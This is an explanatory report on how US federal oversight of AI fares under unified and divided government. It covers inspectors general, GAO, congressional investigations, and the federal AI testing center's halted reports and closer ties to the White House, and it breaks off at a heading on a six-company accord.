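# Designing AI oversight that survives an unwilling executive and a compliant legislature

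## Who can check a federal agency that is deploying AI

Federal oversight of artificial intelligence in the United States means examining, reporting on and sometimes halting the AI systems that government agencies use and that private companies release. Much of this work falls to officials whom the president can dismiss or deprive of funds. Congress can also pass laws, demand documents and withhold funds. This arrangement depends on either the president or Congress objecting when something looks wrong. But the president and the majority in Congress may both support an agency's plan to use a system that helps decide who receives benefits or whom officers stop, or to let a company release a powerful model. Some offices outside that agreement can still investigate the plan, and a few can stop it.

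Government is *unified* when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and *divided* when the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber. Republicans had unified government from 2017 to 2019 and again from 2025, and Democrats had it from 2021 to 2023. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers, so divided government returns in January 2027.

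An *unwilling executive* is a president of either party who, along with the officials who answer to the president, wants a deployment to go ahead and treats any check on it as an obstacle. The president may be acting in good faith, believing for example that delay gives China an advantage or that the watchdog is biased. A *compliant legislature* is a congressional majority of either party that does not use its power to object. It issues no subpoenas, confirms the president's nominees and does not act when rules are broken.

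Unified government makes a compliant legislature more likely but does not guarantee one. In November 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers, President Trump nominated a White House budget official to run Congress's audit office, the GAO. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) quoted Republicans who had doubts about the choice. Divided government constrains the president less than it seems to, because a Senate controlled by the president's party can keep confirming nominees without the House's agreement, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

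### The government's own AI and everyone else's

One kind of AI oversight is control of the government's own use of AI, which is large and growing. Agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in their 2025 inventories, up from about 2,133 the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, though part of the rise is due to fuller reporting. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for these uses. An OMB memorandum applies stricter rules to "high-impact" uses, roughly those whose output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. It gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to test these systems, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who run them and offer people an appeal, or stop using them.

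For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had relabelled systems as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. Energy's two were Microsoft office assistants, and the new label may well be right for them, but the agency that wants a system also chooses its label. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had posted no update and did not answer the reporters.

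The memorandum is a rule that one part of the executive makes for the rest, so a president could withdraw it. Neither party seems to have wanted to so far, since the Trump administration kept many of the practices that the Biden administration had asked agencies to adopt from March 2024. But there are gaps in what agencies must report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks agencies to certify their use of common commercial AI tools, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

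Supervising AI developers is a separate job, where the issue is whether the government will examine a company's system before the public gets it. This job falls largely to a small testing center in the Commerce Department. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In September 2026, Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary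 safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor the pact.

Different institutions can oversee a federal agency's use of AI and a private laboratory's development of it, so treating the two as one problem hides who can act. An agency's internal watchdog can audit the face-recognition app its officers use, but has no authority over a laboratory that does no business with the government. A state legislature can regulate the laboratory but cannot tell federal officers what software to use. When the government takes no action to stop a company from releasing a model, there may be no federal decision for anyone to challenge.

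The two jobs do overlap in procurement, when an agency buys a developer's product. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the senior minority members of two House committees had asked for a closed-door briefing on military AI, covering vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and document retention.

### Who could object

An *oversight body* is any office that can examine, report on or halt the use or release of an AI system. The six kinds that matter here differ in who appoints them, who funds them and whether they can give orders.

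Congressional committees are made up of elected members, led by chairs from the majority party, and funded from Congress's own budget. A committee can subpoena testimony and documents, but halting a program takes a law. Minority members can usually only request information, as the two in the military AI case did.

An *inspector general* (IG) works inside a federal agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints about half of the 74 IGs with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest (Cornett, 2025, *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*). Congress funds IGs, and their funding totaled $3.9 billion in fiscal 2024. They can recommend that an agency drop an AI system, but the agency can decline.

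The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, and Congress funds it. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. According to GAO's *U.S. Comptroller General*, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people, the president nominates one of them, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Much of GAO's work begins with a request from a committee and ends in findings and nonbinding recommendations. GAO reported that one review of how agencies were carrying out federal AI requirements produced 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO called on OMB to close privacy gaps in its guidance.

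Independent commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission, have several members, whom the president appoints to fixed terms with the Senate's consent. Most depend on annual appropriations from Congress. They can give orders within the limits of their statutes, but mainly to companies. Their independence has rested on *for-cause protection*, a law that allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The alternative is *at-will removal*, which lets the president dismiss an official for any reason or none. The Supreme Court's 2026 removal rulings bear directly on which applies.

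Federal judges are also chosen by the president and the Senate, but they serve for life, and Congress, which funds the courts, may not cut a sitting judge's pay. Judges can order an agency to stop what it is doing. In a case that did not concern AI, a judge in Washington struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter records to check against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. But a court has to wait for someone to sue, and that person needs *standing*, a concrete injury that the court can remedy. A plaintiff who wants a court to order an official to act, rather than to stop, generally has to point to a *mandatory duty*, a specific act that a statute requires the official to perform.

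State governments answer to their own voters and spend mostly their own taxes, and no president can dismiss a governor or a state attorney general. They can give binding orders to companies in their jurisdiction, but not to federal agencies. Their main weakness is *preemption*, which occurs when federal law displaces state law.

Most bodies that can check a federal agency have either access to its records or the authority to give orders, but not both. IGs and GAO can obtain an agency's records but can only report what they find. Judges and state officials can give orders, but they know little about what happens inside a federal agency unless somebody tells them. A lawsuit over a government algorithm may therefore depend on an audit published years earlier, so an executive that stops the audit also weakens the lawsuit.

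### Nine ways to disable a check

An executive can usually neutralize an oversight body without abolishing it. Most of the ways to do this have recent examples from Trump's second term, but any president has the same powers.

1. Dismiss its head. Four days into his second term, Trump fired the IGs of 18 agencies, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires, as Cornett recounts.
2. Leave the post vacant. In July 2025, 39 IG positions had no holder. The testing center's director resigned in July 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of its parent institute would fill in.
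3. Appoint an ally. Eric Ueland, Trump's choice to lead GAO, is a senior official at OMB, the office with which GAO has fought over withheld money. Democrats complain that Republicans skipped the bipartisan commission. A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, 2026, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, but one retiring Republican was insisting on a separate floor vote.
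4. Withhold money. An agency cannot spend what Congress has appropriated until OMB releases it, a step called *apportionment*. Withholding such money is *impoundment*. In September 2026 GAO found that the administration had broken the law by cancelling $810 million in spending without Congress's approval, and the same lever works on a watchdog's budget.
5. Refuse data. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, fell short even of the administration's own minimal standards for disclosing AI use.
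6. Stop publication. Administration officials told the testing center in mid-2026 to pause public reports on the models it reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*.
7. Reorganize the office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials of the center would move to the White House and answer to two presidential aides. Critics fear that this will politicize the center's findings; others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.
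8. Override state law. The executive can sue a state, issue a federal rule that displaces the state's, or ask Congress for a preemption statute.
9. Ignore the finding. The administration has dismissed GAO's opinions on the ground that an agency of the legislative branch has no authority over the executive. The budget director called GAO "hyper partisan."

Only some of these moves require Congress to act. Installing an ally at the head of GAO takes a Senate majority, and a preemption statute must pass both chambers. Leaving a post empty, a report unpublished or a letter unanswered requires only that Congress do nothing. Cornett quotes a staff member in an IG office who told Senate investigators in March 2025 that the firings and "the lack of congressional response" had shown that the law on IGs "doesn't protect us at all."

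A legislature can also disable oversight directly. In July 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on a House bill to abolish the council to which the federal IGs belong. Supporters could point to GAO's finding that the council often missed requirements when it investigated allegations of misconduct against IGs. Whether the bill would improve oversight or weaken it depends on what, if anything, would replace the council.

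### What counts as holding up

In cases like these, motives are hard to prove and effects are easier to observe. Three effects matter, and an oversight body can achieve one without the others. It can keep working, with the staff, money and access to records it needs to continue opening inquiries. Its findings can become public, so that legislators, reporters and litigants can use them. And conduct can change, when the agency fixes, pauses or drops the system or the company alters its release.

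In November 2026 the testing center had stopped making its research public, though it still had staff and a budget. It could share what it learned about a model with the White House and the developer, but members of Congress had no report to read. GAO, by contrast, investigated withheld money and published decisions naming the law it thought the administration had broken. The administration rejected GAO's conclusions.

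Changed conduct is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because an agency's compliance record can improve without it. When Veterans Affairs retires a high-impact system, the system is no longer used. Another agency can improve its record in much the same way by moving a system out of the high-impact category, though the software may be running exactly as before.

It is also hard to tell who deserves credit when an agency complies. A 2022 law required agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but the Small Business Administration published its first in March 2026, FedScoop reported. The delay spanned a Democratic and a Republican administration, and both unified and divided government. GAO criticized the agency for the delay, but its report came out about two months after the inventory, so the report's publication cannot have prompted the agency to comply.

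## How much less Congress investigates a president of its own party

A committee investigation is the strongest tool Congress has for finding out how an agency uses software. Political scientists who have counted these investigations mostly find that Congress investigates the executive branch less when the president's party runs the committees. The size of the gap depends on which investigations they count and how far apart the parties are at the time.

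### From no gap to 44 days

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found little difference between postwar congressional investigations under unified and divided government. Mayhew counted only "publicity probes," those with at least 20 days of front-page coverage in the *New York Times* (Kriner and Schickler, *Investigating the President*, 2014). Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz later adjusted his list for the intensity of each probe and found that Congress does investigate more under divided government.

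David Parker and Matthew Dull studied 1,015 investigative hearings from 1947 to 2004, whether or not they made the front page. They measured how often Congress investigated, for how many days, and how many pages it published. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, they found that investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government in the House, but not in the Senate. They also found that popular presidents faced fewer investigations.

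Kriner and Eric Schickler then extended the count to 1898–2014, when Congress spent nearly 12,000 days on investigative hearings, or roughly 200 per two-year Congress, counting both chambers. Divided control of the House and the presidency led to about 44 extra days of investigations, according to LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?*, by the political scientist Kenneth Lowande.

The gap has changed over time. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, Kriner and Schickler divide the period since 1898 into three eras. The parties were far apart from 1898 to 1936 and have been moving apart again since 1981, and in both eras the president's allies in Congress routinely ignored calls for serious investigations. From 1937 to 1980, when a coalition of Southern Democrats and Republicans held much of the power in both chambers, Congress regularly investigated presidents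 of the majority's own party. Democratic chairs Martin Dies and Howard Smith investigated Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal agencies, and J. William Fulbright, another Democratic chair, examined Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. These chairs disagreed with their presidents on policy, which is much rarer now. A legislature is therefore most likely to be compliant when government is unified and the parties are polarized, as they were under Biden in 2021–22 and under Trump in 2025–26.

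Mayhew's result still makes sense for the largest scandals. *Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (Light 2013) lists the 100 most significant investigations of federal failures between 1945 and 2012, including those by presidential commissions. Its percentages imply that about 63 took place under divided government, which was in place for roughly 40 of those 68 years. That is about 1.6 a year, against 1.3 under unified government. Somebody will investigate a disaster like 9/11 or the 2008 financial collapse whoever is in power. But a faulty benefits algorithm seldom makes the front page for 20 days, so a committee run by the president's party can more easily ignore it.

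### Why a friendly chair holds back

Voters tend to judge members of Congress by their party's president, so a committee chair from the president's party who exposes a failure in the administration also damages the party label they will run under. The chair can avoid an investigation without publicly refusing one, because the majority controls the committee's subpoenas, witness list and calendar.

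Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, complained in 2005 that the Republican-controlled Armed Services Committee had taken only five hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The House had earlier spent 140 hours examining whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list. Waxman picked the comparison to embarrass Republicans, but it shows how much discretion a committee chair has over what to investigate and for how long.

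It is hard to tell whether electoral motives drive this pattern, since a majority might also investigate an opposing president because it dislikes the president's policies. Lowande and Peck (2015) tested this in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* using the 17th Amendment, which in 1913 let voters, rather than state legislatures, choose US senators. House members had always faced voters, so the House served as a comparison. Using 353 investigations of alleged executive wrongdoing from 1789 to 1927, they estimated how much divided control raised the chance that a chamber would investigate a given department in a given year. In the Senate the increase was 1 percentage point before the amendment and 23 points after it.

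The result fits the electoral explanation, but it is less certain than it looks. Between 1913 and 1926 the president's opponents controlled the Senate only from 1919 to 1921, just after the First World War, when Congress had plenty to investigate anyway. When Lowande and Peck started the comparison in the 1890s, the effect of divided control also rose in the House, from 13 points to 26, so something besides the amendment may have contributed. When they counted investigations per year instead, the change in the Senate was small and imprecisely estimated.

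Party matters much less outside hearings. Lowande collected records of about 50,000 contacts between individual members of Congress and 16 agencies from 2007 to 2011, which spans the handover from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. In each two-year Congress, a member had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency. A typical increase in the ideological distance between the member and the agency barely changed that chance. Lowande suspects this is because private letters bring no publicity, so members gain little by writing only to the other side's officials.

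But many of those contacts concerned constituents' problems or grants, and an agency can leave a letter unanswered. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, was still demanding that the secretaries of commerce and energy comply with outstanding oversight requests (*Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She had no subpoena power to enforce the demand.

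### The same House majority under two presidents

Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, first under Trump and then under Biden, which makes the two Congresses a useful comparison. In *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, Reynolds and Maehr (2023) tracked every House committee hearing and every publicly released committee letter, and identified those aimed at the executive branch.

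| House oversight of the executive branch | 2019–20 (divided) | 2021–22 (unified) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all House hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of all committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Share of witnesses at these hearings who came from agencies | 43% | 51% |

Hearings fell by a fifth, partly because House committees held fewer hearings of every kind. Letters fell much further, to about a third of their earlier number. The pandemic exaggerates that drop, because committees that could not meet in person in 2020 wrote letters instead. But the figures for 2021–22 also include the committee that investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, which sent more than 30% of the House's oversight letters in 2021. Much of its work concerned Trump, who had by then left office, so the figures overstate how much the Democratic majority scrutinized the Biden administration.

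In the last row of the table, by contrast, agency officials made up a larger share of witnesses when the president's party controlled the House. Reynolds and Maehr suggest that a majority with a friendly president wants officials' help in writing policy, and they also note that several Trump officials refused to appear in 2019 and 2020. Someone studying how an agency tests its AI systems might learn more from a smaller number of hearings with cooperative officials than from a larger number that officials refuse to attend, if the committee chair asks about the testing.

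Reynolds and Maehr cite research finding that committees with few staff do not hold more hearings under divided government. AI oversight needs people who can read a vendor's contract or a test report, so a majority that wants to investigate may still lack the staff to do it.

### What unified government still investigates

Unified government produces about as much oversight as divided government during one period, the first two years after a party regains unified control. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, counted days of oversight hearings in each chamber from 1947 to 2010. In those first two years, a chamber held about 85 more hearing days a year than it did later in a stretch of unified government. That increase is more than a quarter of the average of 292, and they could not distinguish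 it statistically from the increase under divided government.

The burst of hearings was larger when the other party had held the White House for longer. For the House, MacDonald and McGrath's model predicts about 450 hearing days a year after the other party has had one presidential term and more than 625 after three. They conclude that committees use a friendly administration to undo its predecessor's decisions. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sharply cut enforcement under a Reagan appointee without any change in the law, so in 1993 Democrats could press it to restore enforcement without passing a new law. A committee in this position would look hard at a screening algorithm that the last president's appointees had installed, but it has much less reason to examine one that its own president is installing.

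Committees under unified government also investigate other targets. Before the Republican Congress of 2025, the law firm Akin predicted in *Congressional Investigations* that committees would look mainly outside the federal government, including at private companies. By August 2026, K&L Gates' *Congressional Investigations* (2026) described the Republican majority's oversight as extensive. Unified government may therefore protect an agency's use of AI from investigation better than it protects an AI company.

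In November 2026 the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, saying that it had received input from senior levels of the US government. At the time, Congress was asking whether the company had complied with export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the reactions. Three House Republicans said that the reinstatement did not erase the national security questions, and three Republican-controlled committees had scheduled an interview with Huang for December 1. John Curtis, a Republican senator, asked who in the government had weighed in. So members of the president's party do sometimes object, at least on national security and after losing an election. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls, was no longer on the witness list for a Senate Banking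 Committee hearing on December 3.

### What an investigation changes

Hearings can lower public support for a president. Kriner and Schickler identified 3,507 hearings from 1953 to 2006 that involved alleged misconduct in the executive branch, and compared the number of hearing days in each month with the president's approval rating. Unpopular presidents attract investigations, so a simple correlation would overstate the effect of hearings. Kriner and Schickler therefore used only the variation in hearings that came from how many days Congress was in session. Going from no hearing days in a month to 20 lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points, and the effect could accumulate over months of hearings.

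The method assumes that the congressional calendar affects a president's approval only through investigations, which is debatable because a Congress in session also produces stalled bills and public quarrels. Kriner and Schickler supported the result with an experiment in April 2011. They recruited 1,167 people online to read versions of a news story about greenhouse gas rules under Obama. Among those who read only that the rules were coming, 48% approved of Obama. Approval was 8 points lower when the story said a Democratic Senate committee was investigating an abuse of power, and 5.5 points lower when it was a Republican House committee. When the story attributed the same charge to "some political observers," approval hardly changed. The sample was not nationally representative, and the Republican result was only borderline significant. Still, an investigation by the president's own party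 seems to lower approval at least as much as one by opponents, which gives a committee chair from that party another reason not to start one.

Kriner and Schickler also found that 9,761 oversight hearings with no specific allegation of misconduct had no measurable effect on presidential approval. A hearing on how well an agency monitors its software would usually fall into this group. It might improve the software, but it would put little political pressure on the president.

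Party control seems to have more effect on whether Congress investigates than on how well it does so. Light's list is more useful for judging the quality of investigations. Light scored each of the 100 investigations on 11 qualities, such as thoroughness and visibility, and on how much the government responded. About 32% earned the top rating for quality under divided government, and about the same share did under unified government. Since Watergate, 46% of investigations under divided government and 43% under unified government had at least a fair amount of impact. Investigations under divided government were somewhat more durable (41% against 30%), meaning that their findings lasted long enough for someone to act on them. The scores are Light's own judgments, and a list of the most significant investigations leaves out those that a friendly committee chair never opened.

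One of the investigations Light rated highest took place under unified government. In 1993 Waxman, then a subcommittee chair, began an investigation of the tobacco industry that brought company executives before Congress and released thousands of pages of internal documents. Congress passed no tobacco law that year, but the committee supplied facts that states could use in court. State attorneys general sued the companies and won a settlement worth more than $200 billion, and about fifteen years later Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products. However, the investigation targeted an industry, and its findings did not embarrass the Clinton administration.

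Divided government also seems to affect how Congress writes laws. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied major postwar statutes in *Delegating Powers* (1999) and found that Congress leaves the executive less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. David Lewis, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), found that agencies created under divided government are more likely to have some insulation from the president, such as fixed terms or a board with several members. A Congress that distrusts the president is therefore the most likely to write strong protections for an AI oversight body, but the president is also most likely to veto its bill.

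### What a new majority can do in 2027

The new Democratic majorities take over on January 3, 2027. The studies predict more investigations, especially in the House, and more letters to agencies. The parties are highly polarized, and Trump's approval was below 40% before the election, according to NPR. Both conditions are associated with more investigations. The Brookings figures suggest that fewer officials will appear to answer questions.

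CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) lists immigration enforcement among the subjects House Democrats are expected to investigate. Lofgren, the likely chair of the science committee, told FedScoop that the committee has "a lot to cover" (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, 2026). Lofgren had already notified agencies, companies and individuals on November 12 to keep their records, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026).

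Plans that directly concern AI have so far focused on companies and chips. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to be speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of the Commerce Department under Lutnick. Senator Andy Kim wants Huang, Lutnick and the treasury secretary to testify under oath. In *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, the law firm Wiley expects Democrats to make data centers central to their oversight and ask who pays for the extra power generation and transmission. These are only announcements so far. Committees have limited staff and hearing days, so an investigation of Nvidia's exports could leave little time to examine the software that decides who receives benefits.

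New laws are further off. In *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, Wilkins (2026) reports that incoming Democrats are preparing many rules for the technology industry. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote by keeping debate open. Democrats gained seven seats in the election, bringing them to 54. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto," and Democrats are even further from the votes needed to override a veto.

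The new majority has more leverage when the president needs its agreement. Congress must pass 12 appropriations bills a year, and Democrats can use them to bargain for conditions on an AI program. Trump will also need some Democratic votes to confirm a cabinet secretary, though an acting official can run a department temporarily without a vote. Committees can also hold hearings, publish what they learn and request GAO audits without the president's approval.

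Congressional subpoenas can take years to enforce. If an official refuses to comply, the House can vote to hold the official in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, but the president's appointees decide whether to prosecute. A Republican House tried this in 2012 against Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, over documents about a failed gun-trafficking operation, and the department declined to prosecute. The House can also sue, but its lawsuit over the Holder documents outlasted Obama's presidency. A Democratic House went to court for testimony from Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, whom it had subpoenaed in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. An administration could plausibly use litigation to keep information about an AI system from Congress until 2029.

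Committees do better when someone else has already gathered the facts. On December 2, a month before Democrats take over the committees, Lofgren asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest between the administration and Nvidia, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). A report from the inspector general could give the new majority material for a hearing without a subpoena fight, if the inspector general agrees to investigate and keeps the job long enough to finish.

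## The federal AI testing center and the White House accord

The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing center, has given Lofgren's committee little information. In October 2026 Lofgren told Lutnick that the department had not produced a single document or formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). During 2026 the administration also fired one of the center's directors, stopped its public reports and drew its staff toward the White House, all without needing a vote in Congress.

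### An office without a law

The Commerce Department founded the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops technical standards. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The institute had no power to make developers hand over models, so it tested them by agreement, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and published some of the results.

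Government was divided at the time, with Republicans controlling the House. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to write the institute into law, but Congress passed none of them, so the next president could undo the arrangement alone. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, which ended the reporting requirement, but he kept the institute. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new name as part of a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. The center is now called CAISSI because an executive order of September 29, 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

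The center still has no founding statute, although a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). No law makes the center independent, although a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News called it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary can replace its director, reassign its staff or give it a different job. Its British counterpart is also part of a government department and has no statute of its own. The British office has a budget about eight times the center's $10 million, so its advantage is in money and staff more than in legal protection.

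The Associated Press compared the center with the federal highway safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Congress gave that agency its powers. It can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's permission, whereas the center can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

### Who can act on a test result

In 2026 the administration moved back toward examining models before their release. A draft executive order that Politico published on May 22 proposed a 90-day review window. Trump put off signing it after the industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, objected. The order Trump signed in June allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Stanciuc notes that developers submit their models voluntarily,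 so a company can decline even the shorter review.

The federal government can stop a model by other means. That same month, it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The company said it would disable both for all its customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Commerce Department enforces export controls, but the testing center does not, and the officials who impose them answer to the president.

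A president worried about a model can therefore act on a bad test result within days. If the president wants the model released, the center cannot stop it. Its staff can warn their superiors, but if the superiors are not persuaded, only outsiders who have read the findings can still apply pressure, so losing the right to publish would harm an office like this more than losing a director.

### From a dismissal to an informal reporting line

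In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired the same person within days, the Associated Press reported. The director does not need Senate confirmation and can be fired without cause, so no one outside the executive branch had to approve either decision.

Also that April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. Reuters reported this in October, citing The Information, which attributed it to a senior Commerce official. The center formally remained part of NIST, but two of the president's aides now helped run it. This reorganization did not require anyone to issue an order or notify Congress.

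The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that no one had given a reason, so Fall's exit is poor evidence of pressure from above. The administration is responsible, however, for leaving the post without a permanent holder afterwards. As of November, the head of NIST was still doing both jobs.

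The halt to public reports came between the two departures. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported it on June 10, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Until then the center had kept publishing under Trump. In September 2025, for instance, it released an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and security. That result suited an administration competing with China, so the halt deprived it of some favorable publicity as well as sparing it awkward findings.

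There are legitimate reasons to keep some test results private. A report that explains how a model helped someone write malicious software could help others do the same, and a developer may show more to a tester who will not publish trade secrets. But the government could address both concerns by publishing reports with the dangerous or proprietary parts removed, as agencies do with other sensitive reports. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many of the testing program's rules are secret too. The security argument is even weaker for these rules, because they reveal nothing about a particular model's flaws.

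The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. In November, Cairncross' office declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Lutnick had invited that office to co-manage the center.

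Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. That month Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center had no leader and that its assessment of Chinese models had gaps, according to Targeted News Service. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. In October a Republican, Mike Rounds, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in writing to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

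So members of both parties cared about the subject under unified government, but a letter cannot compel an answer. Divided government would not have prevented the dismissal, the vacancy or the publication halt, because the administration needed no one's consent for any of them. But it would have let an opposition chair subpoena the unpublished reports. The new Democratic chairs can try that from January 2027, though enforcing a subpoena can take a long time.

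On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The October account of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House also relied on an unnamed source. The two accounts came from different people and both suggest closer ties to the White House, but neither shows that anyone has altered a finding.

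Whatever the motives behind it, the arrangement could weaken internal oversight of model testing. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine work done inside the department, but the White House has no inspector general. If decisions about testing move to the White House, the internal watchdog best placed to review them may be able to see only the department's side of the correspondence.

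### The ban on political interference

The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy used to protect its scientists against this kind of pressure. Wang (2026) found, in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, that the department removed the policy's ban on political interference in August 2026. The change followed a Census Bureau report with ties to a think tank aligned with Trump.

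The policy is department-wide, and the center is part of the department through NIST, so the change very probably applies to the center's staff. This is an inference from the organization chart, since the known dispute concerned the Census Bureau. A bureau can also have its own integrity policy, like the one NOAA, the department's weather and oceans agency, adopted in 2011. If NIST has separate rules that still ban interference, the center's scientists could appeal to those.

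The ban probably would not have saved the public reports. The halt was public knowledge by June 10, nearly three months before news of the policy change. An administration can also describe a decision not to publish as a security judgment, which makes interference hard to prove. The ban would have been more useful to a scientist whose superior told them to change a result, because the scientist could have cited a specific rule in a complaint. But the department wrote the rule and could delete it, so the rule was least dependable when the department's own leaders were interfering.

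### What the center might gain from the White House

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the center's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made, according to Reuters. This explanation is plausible, because the government's testing of frontier models, the most capable ones, involves intelligence and cybersecurity agencies as well as Commerce, and a $10 million office inside a standards agency is badly placed to settle disputes among them. Being closer to Trump might also bring the center the extra money that some observers hope for.

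A tester who can advise the president directly may also change more than one who publishes. The export controls on Anthropic's models took effect immediately, and a public report has no such force. If the center had been able to show its evidence to the people deciding on those controls, their decision might have been better informed, whichever way it went.

But these benefits depend on the president wanting to hear bad news. If the president is set on releasing a model, a director who works for White House aides has less protection than one who works for a department, and has no public report to cite. No extra money had arrived by November. The administration's case for influence doesn't really justify secrecy, because a statute could give the center both access to the White House and a duty to publish.

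### What six companies signed

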